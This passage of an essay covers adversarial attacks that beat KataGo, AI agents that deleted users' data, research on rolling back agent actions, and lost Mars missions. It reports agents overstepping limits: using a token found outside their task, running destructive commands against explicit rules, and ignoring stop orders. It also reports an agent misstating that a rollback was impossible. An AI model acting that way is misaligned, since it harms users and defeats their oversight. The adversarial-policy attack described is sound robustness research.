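A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), instead used KataGo, a stronger open-source program, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It included only the first 60 moves of each game. A score of 100 means that the human's move was as good as KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

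They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Such moves should come later as the database grows, and until 2016 they did. After that, players began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

The two changes were connected. Before the superhuman programs, a novel move scored on average 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

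The researchers tested whether players had simply memorised what the programs recommended. They excluded the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had improved too. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which time 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. They looked as well at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendation, where a memorised sequence would have run out. They then added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database as though they dated from before AlphaGo, so that a human move that copied one of them would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed after this addition.

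These tests rule out rote copying as the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence against looser imitation, because a player can use a program's pattern in a position where KataGo would prefer another move, or copy the program's second-best suggestion.

The two studies fit together fairly well. In 2023 Shin and colleagues treated the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single change, whereas the earlier work suggests that most of the benefit came in the second part of that period, about nineteen months after Lee's defeat. Both found the improvement early in the game, though the 2023 study covered only the first 60 moves. Neither can prove what caused it, because every professional in the world lived through the same events at about the same time. The soldiers are the nearest thing to a comparison group. The 2023 study also doesn't establish whether novelty improved play or stronger players simply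 felt freer to experiment.

Some of the change in style may have begun earlier. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly unsettled groups and contested areas across the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure stayed roughly level until 2007, began to climb after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The climb started at about the time the first respectable programs based on random simulation appeared, eight years before AlphaGo. Because the measure tracks complexity rather than quality of play, its rise does not contradict the flat line before 2016. If professionals now accept more complex positions than they used to, they may have improved somewhat in the middle game even though the gap over moves 51 to 140 is unchanged, since they are making errors of the same size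 in harder positions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the programs had learned. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from a program and teach it to people directly. They used DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along inferior lines it had searched but not chosen. They looked for a direction in this space of numbers that consistently separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept, a pattern that AlphaZero's choices seemed to follow whether or not chess players had a word for it.

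Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on a few positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. The concept also had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then took part in an experiment. They first solved a set of positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first. With only four players, practice or luck could account for part of the gain, and the experiment measured puzzle solving rather than later tournament results. Still, it suggests that expert humans can learn at least some of what a superhuman program has discovered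 once somebody picks out suitable examples. Unlike Arbital's eleventh-century household, these players could follow a demonstration they would not have invented.

### Shin Jin-seo's revised plan

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, showed how quickly a modern professional can learn from a defeat. He played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points at the start. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game heavily on 17 July after an early move he had not expected.

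Two days later he switched to a long, well-known opening sequence that filled a large part of the board early, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The sequence left KataGo less room to make up its deficit. He said afterwards that the opening had gone as planned, but that at one stage in the middle game he thought he was losing. He won by four and a half points, and on 21 July he won the deciding game by eleven and a half.

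Shin needed to find a way of playing in which KataGo's superior understanding of the game would matter less often, but he did not need to match that understanding. The handicap gave him a lead to protect. He also had the advantage of five hours of thinking time a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

### A trap for superhuman programs

KataGo can lose without any handicap to a far weaker opponent that knows the right trick. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the trick by training another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program could query KataGo's network but not inspect its internals, and it learned from games against a fixed copy.

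Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained a new attacker against this version, it learned an attack that was much harder to block.

In the new attack, the attacker builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, a shape that rarely occurs in ordinary games. The attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere and builds what looks like an overwhelming lead. Then the attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

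Players measure a Go program's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at that setting, and in 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about novice level.

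People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS server. He then beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

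The researchers published one of Pelrine's games against JBXKata005 with the turning points marked. He had set up the frame for the ring by move 41 and had loosely surrounded it by move 133. By move 189 the ring still had several liberties but could not be saved, and the game was decided. He captured it on move 237, and the program resigned only then, after making 24 moves in a lost position.

The researchers did not publish the program's estimates for that game. But in the games between their attacker and KataGo, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often collapsed just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate is still high many moves after KataGo has "irreversibly lost". In another published game, where move 189 was also decisive, KataGo could have saved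 its ring until then with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

Like Deep Blue's missed draw, KataGo's failure came partly from not searching far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But against stronger opponents, the attacker also made the capture unavoidable further in advance. In a sample of games against KataGo at ten million visits, the ring was beyond saving an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against a version that searched far less. In five positions from games against KataGo at a million visits, it found no saving move even with a billion visits.

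### Training the weakness away

KataGo does not learn from losing a game, because its network stays the same until somebody trains a new one. David Wu, who created the program, therefore had to learn from its losses and change its training. From mid-December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games began from positions in which the attack was already under way, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

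Retraining the networks worked against the original attacker, which soon lost almost every game to them. It did not work for long against attackers that could also retrain. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the earlier work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, adds a result at deeper search. The table shows the results of the best cyclic attack against each network.

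| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Retraining helped, since no later attack matched the first one's 97 per cent win rate, but the figures do not show steady progress. At 65,536 visits, the attack on the May 2024 network won twice as often as the attack on the December 2023 network, even though Wu had added examples of the latest attacks to the training material in February. Wu's examples had not removed the weakness, but the later network was not necessarily weaker, because the attackers differed in design and in how long they had trained.

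Tseng and colleagues tried two more thorough remedies. In the first, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just studied more than 95 per cent of the time, provided it could search a little. Yet the final attacker won 42 per cent of its games against KataGo with 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which had seen none of the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when KataGo had 4,096.

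Their other remedy was to change the network's design, to test a theory about the cause. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on a large ring. The team trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top professionals but still lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker adapted to it. A likely remaining explanation is that these programs train only by playing against themselves, and an opponent that never sets the trap gives a network little reason to learn about it.

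Wang and colleagues had looked inside the network for an explanation. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, which was enough to break the ring without changing the best move. KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, and a few components deep in the network responded strongly to the change. This response is a symptom of the problem, and the researchers doubt that it is the root cause. People understood how to carry out the attack, and how to defend against it, well before they understood why the programs were vulnerable to it.

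For a human, the first kind of understanding is enough. A novice who has heard the trick explained can watch for rings of any size or position and connect them to safety. The retrained networks learned to handle the rings they had studied, but a longer ring, or one with a smaller group inside, could still defeat them. The professionals in the 2023 study appear to have generalised better, since they improved even where they were not copying a program. But their test was easier, because nobody had trained an opponent to find what they had failed to learn.

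Tseng and colleagues see some hope of solving the problem. Defending against a known attack took little computation, and over their nine rounds, finding attacks took eighteen times as much. A faster way of finding attacks would let a program train against many more of them, perhaps enough to cover the whole family. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still probing it.

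How KataGo would fare today is uncertain. There appears to be no published test of any network later than that of May 2024, although training has continued and KataGo now supports transformer networks. After the vision transformer's defeat, there is little reason to expect a change of design to be enough on its own. Shin Jin-seo's wins in 2026 do not resolve the uncertainty, because he had a two-stone start and the account of his second game describes a sound opening and an accurate endgame, with no ring. The latest published evidence is therefore more than two years old, and in it the attacker still won more than half its games.

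## AI agents that destroy data before anyone reviews the action

KataGo took dozens of moves to lose a ring of stones, so a spectator who knew the trick could have seen the loss coming, but an AI agent can do its damage in seconds. An agent is a language model connected to tools that run the commands it writes. In 2025 and 2026, several agents deleted data that their users needed. A competent engineer who saw the commands beforehand would have refused to run them, but the agents ran them before anyone had looked. These cases show that agents can act before people review their actions. They are not evidence of strategy, since the agents were neither hostile nor smarter than their users and were not competing with anyone.

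### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

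The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it came across a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's data. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the company instructions. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

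Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so the command seemed to have destroyed the backups along with the data. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane noticed the loss almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. He also asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether production used the same volume, had not read the documentation, and had broken a rule against running destructive commands unless asked. Crane called this a confession. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what produced the command. But Crane could check most of the explanation against what had happened, and it appears to have been accurate.

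The accurate account of the deletion did not restore any data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from PocketOS's customers, which had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

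On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. He explained that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He didn't say which copy Railway had used, but it must have existed before the agent sent its command.

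It had therefore seemed too late to reverse the agent's action after nine seconds, but it was still possible three days later. Crane had correctly understood what the agent did but was wrong about whether anyone could reverse it. The recovery could not undo the disruption the rental businesses had already faced on Saturday.

Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full control of the account. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens were available, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

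### Other deletions, and one that an agent did not cause

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which hosts software and offers AI to write it. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no further changes, but it wiped a production database with records of more than 1,200 executives. When he questioned it afterwards, it said that it had broken his instruction and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover, as Kasparov gave up a position he could still save. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

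Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and told it to suggest what to delete or archive but do nothing until she approved. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited context, and the condensed version left out her instruction. In February 2026, the agent began clearing the inbox without her approval. Yue saw it happening and ordered it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Afterwards it acknowledged that it had broken her rule.

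Yue noticed the problem at once and understood it well enough to give the right order, but she could not control the agent remotely. Deleted mail usually stays in a trash folder for some weeks, so she may have been able to restore much of it. Her small trial had not revealed the fault because it appeared only when the inbox was large.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he would have used to restore them, while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Claude had advised him against putting the new site on the same infrastructure as an existing one. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a snapshot that he could not see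 and restored the records about a day later. As in the PocketOS case, the customer thought the data was gone while the hosting company still had a copy.

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work but noted that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claim as disputed on the day it appeared. The story spread anyway. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, added that the premiere had moved from 22 November to 2027.

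Prada (2026) reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* that TV4 then blamed human error and a failed backup. Priestley (2026) wrote in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster's investigation had found no AI involvement. TV4 was investigating its own embarrassment, but its account is still better evidence than an anonymous one. The case probably does not belong among AI incidents, and anyone who drew a lesson about agents from the first reports was probably misled. The raw footage survived, so editors could recut the series.

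### Lengthening the correction window

Railway changed its API within days, announcing on 1 May that a volume deleted through it would remain recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). Deletions made by hand in its dashboard already had this delay. The company also began delaying the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for more, including tokens limited to particular operations and a confirmation step that no agent could complete by itself. He argued that written instructions to the model can't be the only safeguard, because both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent rules that it broke.

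A 48-hour delay would have been more than enough time for Crane, who needed ten minutes. It would not help a business that closes for the weekend, because a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would be unrecoverable by Monday morning unless Railway still had a disaster backup. The delay also applies only to deleting the volume, so an agent that can log in to the database can still empty it.

Two years earlier, Shishir Patil and colleagues at Berkeley argued in *GoEX* (2024) that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to judge the code that will carry it out. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a script will file their documents correctly can easily check afterwards. The researchers therefore suggested letting agents act first and having people approve or reject the outcome. This is safe only if the person can undo the action or somebody has limited the possible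 damage in advance, for instance by giving the agent access to only a few files.

The prototype used a different undo method for each type of system. It could wait to commit a database change until the user confirmed it, and it kept earlier versions of files. For an online service, a language model could write a command to reverse the original command. The reversing command may be wrong, and some services have no command that can undo the action.

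PocketOS had neither of these protections. Crane judged the result correctly within minutes, but the token did not limit the damage and the API had no undo. In terms of the hypothetical plan that gains 10 or loses 100, he was acting immediately with no undo but believed he had one.

A backup also has to work. *GoEX* appeared before most agents ran for hours at a time, and later work gives more attention to recovery in practice. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that engineers test a recovery procedure covering stored memory, software versions and the steps for restoring service, rather than rely on an informal instruction to restore the old settings. It also advises engineers to identify irreversible effects before turning the agent on, and to control those effects more strictly.

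### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

In 2026, several research groups tried to identify systematically which agent actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five classes by reversibility and applies these classes to 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

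| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state, which the agent's user can put back exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result and a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
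| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Never act without explicit approval | 115 |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, the researchers classified 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible.

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion met the first requirement because a copy existed, but only Railway could restore it, so the deletion fits R3 better than R4. Nobody at PocketOS knew on the Saturday that Railway could restore the data. Classifying an action in advance requires the knowledge of backups that Crane lacked.

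Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes to study what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. Their rule is to find the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new request, and to return to the step just before it:

rollback point = (number of the earliest conflicting step) − 1

Suppose an agent planning a conference books a hotel in Lyon at step 4 and emails the guests at step 7, and the organiser then moves the event to Lille. The agent should keep steps 1 to 3, cancel the hotel, send a correction and plan again from step 4. The Lyon booking has to be undone, but going back further than that would discard good work. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this method produced results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

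Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility", and that better planning cannot undo the harm from an irreversible step already taken. This follows from their definitions, as they acknowledge. They also score each task by the share of its tools that are harmless or exactly reversible, and claim that this share gives a minimum for how many actions to expect that are neither. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and an agent with ten safe tools and one for making payments may use the payment tool for most of its actions.

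### Forgetting an action and undoing it

An agent's record of what it has done is only data, so its operator can always delete the last twenty steps and continue from an earlier point. Zhai and colleagues distinguish this record from the state of the world, which an operator can restore only in part. Deleting the record of a payment does not return the money, and an agent with no record of the payment may make it again. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system, ACRFence, that keeps a separate log of irreversible effects to limit what the agent may retry after its operator restores an earlier checkpoint.

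Restoring the environment and keeping the agent's memory is more useful than the reverse. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's working environment and context to a checkpoint together, while retaining information from the abandoned attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool it can call when its approach is failing, which returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The agent can then use the lesson when it tries again, but only in an environment that somebody can restore, such as a set of files on a test machine.

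Sent messages are outside any such environment. The sender may be able to delete a message, but the recipient may already have read it, forwarded it or acted on it. A settled payment is in someone else's account, and the account holder has to agree or be compelled to return it. Copied data is even harder to recall, because erasing one copy leaves the others, and the owner may not know how many there are. In all three cases, the effect depends on people or machines the agent's user does not control.

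Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because nobody can withdraw what the reader has learned. The first view is reasonable if the email gave a wrong meeting time, and the second if it leaked a password, so any single label for "send email" will sometimes be wrong. The label researchers choose also determines how often the agent has to ask permission.

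### How few systems offer rollback

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. That count includes three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, which is the rarest. Ding and colleagues also point out that unless an agent logs which records led to each action, nobody can tell which actions to reverse when a record turns out to be false.

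The survey covers selected research on agents' memory, so it does not show that 94 per cent of agents in use lack rollback. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a different sample of 63 papers, technical documents and policy sources. Forty clearly described how agents access their tools and 37 clearly described how people monitor them, but only six specified where a person could intervene and only two specified how to recover from a mistake. Companies may have recovery procedures that they do not publish, as Railway's disaster backups suggest. Shi and DiFranzo add that the placement of checks matters more than their number. Frequent requests for approval teach people to click without reading, and a request that arrives after a payment has gone out is too late to stop it.

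### Testing the reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi, who published their tests in November 2026, first checked their labels. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and also an author, the comparison can't establish which ratings were right, but it suggests that people who apply the same definitions will often disagree.

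The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their system would have paused for approval. Some runs included attacks, in which someone had planted instructions in material the agent would read. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have paused before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have paused in 18.

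The whole difference of 11 comes from the system treating any web page fetch as a possible leak once an agent has read any data, because a web address can itself carry information out. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the score fell to 18. All the recordings came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well behind the best models by then. Nobody knows whether a person would have refused the action when asked.

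In 1,209 runs without an attack, the system asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule, so both rules interrupt people often. Of the 770 such runs in which the agent had completed its task, 119 would have finished without a request. An agent that stops this often loses much of the speed that made it attractive, and its user may start to approve everything.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery. They had an agent edit a file after saving a copy, sometimes let a colleague edit the file afterwards, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's change. Each result below was the same in all four test files.

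| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

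A rollback can thus return a system exactly to its earlier state and still destroy data. In a database test, the researchers undid an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table. This restored the database to its earlier state, but it also deleted a record that someone had added in the meantime. PocketOS may have faced the same problem on a larger scale. By the time Railway recovered the April data, PocketOS had been running on its three-month-old backup since Saturday, and simply replacing that with the recovered database would have erased any bookings its customers had entered since then.

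## Spacecraft: repairs from a distance

Railway could restore PocketOS's data because its engineers could still reach a copy. Engineers usually lose that kind of access once they launch a spacecraft. They can send it commands and new software by radio for as long as it can receive them, and astronauts can occasionally visit a craft near Earth, but nobody can bring a Mars probe back for repair. NASA lost two Mars missions, in 1982 and 1993, and repaired two other spacecraft, the Hubble telescope and Voyager 1, after serious faults. The decisive actions in these cases were the engineers' own mistakes or the failure of a part, and nobody was working against them.

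### Viking 1: an update that misdirected the antenna

The Viking 1 lander landed on Mars on 20 July 1976 for a mission planned to last 90 days. Six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data about once a week, but three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Battery failure had already ended the Viking 2 lander's work in 1980, according to *Viking Lander 2 Mission Concluded* from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran both missions for NASA. After consulting battery experts in August 1982, JPL engineers decided to discharge the remaining batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time.

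*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the fullest record of what followed. On 19 November 1982, a ground station in Australia sent the new battery instructions, and the lander's expected transmission did not arrive. NASA's page on the Viking missions dates the faulty command to 11 November. If that is right, about a week passed before anyone could have noticed, because the lander transmitted only every seven or eight days.

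The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch, and on 23 November they sent commands to close it. By 26 November they had found a worse problem. The battery instructions had overwritten the antenna-pointing settings in the computer's memory, so the lander was using battery values to aim its antenna and no longer pointed it at Earth.

One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so any command to correct the error had to arrive through the equipment that the error had misdirected. In January 1982, to prepare for the loss of the second receiver, the engineers had given the lander a program that would make it transmit unprompted after about two months without a command. But it would transmit through the same antenna with the same pointing settings, so the program didn't protect against this fault.

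The engineers ran an old simulation of the lander with the battery values in place of the pointing settings, and calculated that the antenna would sweep past Earth only by chance, on particular days. They also calculated that a ground transmitter running at 80 kilowatts would deliver ten to twenty-five times the power the lander needed to receive a command, even with its antenna pointing the wrong way.

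At first, operators had to enter each command by hand, which took two minutes. On 9 December they discovered that they had left a required string of bits out of three earlier transmissions, making those transmissions useless. By February, new software let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They tried to restart the computer, switched to the spare transmitter, and ordered the antenna to the end of its range so that the computer would again have the antenna's correct position. Nothing worked, and the project ended the effort in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced one last attempt to listen, on 5 May.

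The overwritten settings convincingly explain the first missed transmission. They explain the permanent silence less well, because if the power calculation was right, some of the later commands should have got through. To explain this, Mudgway mentions that the simulation may have given the wrong direction for the antenna, the antenna may have stuck, or the protective switch may have shut down the computer. Nobody could check, so it is unclear whether the correction window closed as soon as the lander carried out the update or some time in the following weeks.

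Soviet controllers lost a Mars probe in much the same way in 1988. According to *Phobos 1 Lost*, a typing error turned a routine command into one that shut down the craft's attitude control. The probe tumbled and could no longer point its antenna at Earth. Commands that can affect how a spacecraft points its antenna need more checking than others, because after a wrong one there may be no way to send a correction.

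### Mars Observer: fourteen minutes without data

NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992 and planned to begin putting it into orbit around Mars on 24 August 1993. On the evening of 21 August, California time, the craft began to pressurise its fuel tanks by firing small explosive charges that opened valves and let in helium. Stored commands first switched off the transmitter to protect its delicate amplifier tubes from the shock. The signal stopped on schedule, and controllers expected it to return after fourteen minutes, but it never did.

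With no wreckage and no data from the critical minutes, an independent board under Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory worked by elimination. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how the board started with about 60 possible failures and kept only those that could have silenced the craft at once. It then dropped random breakdowns, since one would have had to happen during the fourteen silent minutes after eleven months of flight. A breakdown equally likely at any moment of the flight had about a one in 34,000 chance of happening then. Finally, it dropped failures that would not have kept the craft silent for hours or days, and those it could not connect with the pressurisation.

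One early suspect was the oscillator used as the craft's main clock, because it contained transistors from the same batch as some that had failed in a ground test of another satellite. When engineers simulated its failure, they found that the craft's signal should have become detectable again after about an hour and a half. For the silence to continue, the backup oscillator would also have had to fail, which the board considered highly unlikely.

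The board concluded that the most probable cause was a leak inside the propulsion system. During the flight, some of the oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide, could have seeped past two valves meant to hold it back and condensed in cold tubing. When the valves opened on 21 August, the helium would have pushed it into a line containing the fuel, monomethyl hydrazine, which ignites on contact with it. The line could then have burst, and the escaping helium would have spun the craft too fast to receive commands or keep its batteries charged. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses both Mars losses in an argument about superintelligent AI, but gets a detail of each wrong. It places the explosion at an engine restart, and it describes Viking's antenna as pointing at an orbiter that controllers had switched off in 1980.

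Tests gave this explanation some support. JPL found that even valves that were working properly could have let through one or two grams of oxidiser in eleven months, and the board calculated that burning less than a tenth of a gram would release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the tubing. But when an Air Force laboratory mixed the two chemicals in similar pipes, most trials produced no pressure surge, though one with four grams reached 4,500 pounds per square inch. None of the trials reproduced weightlessness, and the computer simulations that predicted a burst assumed that the chemicals had mixed completely.

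The board therefore kept three other candidates. A pressure regulator might have stuck open and burst a tank. One of the explosive charges might have shot out of its valve and hit the fuel tank; similar charges had shot out at about 200 metres a second in European tests. Or the shock might have caused a short circuit in the power supply. Inspectors who opened the spare power unit found three of ten diodes misaligned and touching or nearly touching the metal case. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reported a separate review that weighted the explanations slightly differently and added two more, a failure that disabled both computers and one that disabled both transmitters.

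If the line did burst, the correction window probably closed before anyone on Earth could have known it had opened. Radio signals took 19 minutes to arrive, so when controllers failed to receive the signal, whatever had happened was at least 19 minutes old. They spent the next two months trying to restore contact. In September they ordered the craft to turn on a small separate beacon and enlisted radio telescopes in the United States and Britain to listen for it. But they had earlier put the craft in a safe mode that prevented the beacon from turning on, and nobody realised this until the board was writing its report.

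### What engineers learned without knowing the cause

NASA's board criticised the decision to switch off the transmitter. The risk to its tubes was very low, according to the report, and engineers could have tested in advance whether the tubes would survive the shock. With the transmitter on, controllers could have pressurised the tanks one step at a time and perhaps caught the failure before it became fatal. At the least, they would very likely have known the cause afterwards. The board recommended continuing to transmit data during critical events, which helps regardless of what causes the next failure.

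Other lessons address a leak that may never have happened. NASA's *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996) recommends that later designers keep the two systems apart. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) warns that after such a leak, the craft's protective software would have kept it from steadying itself. Acting on both lessons is sensible even if something else destroyed Mars Observer, because the tests had shown that valves of this kind leak and the simulations had shown that the software would respond badly.

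The board found a more general mistake in the use of proven parts. The valves had worked well on satellites orbiting Earth, where the pipes stay warm and engineers can clear them regularly, but they had never had to hold back oxidiser in the cold for eleven months. According to CosmoQuest's *This Week in Space History* (2022), planners originally intended to pressurise the tanks a month after launch, which would have left far less time for oxidiser to build up. They moved the step to the end of the journey to avoid bursting the tanks earlier, and if the board's leading explanation is right, that change helped cause the accident.

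### Hubble: a precise mistake

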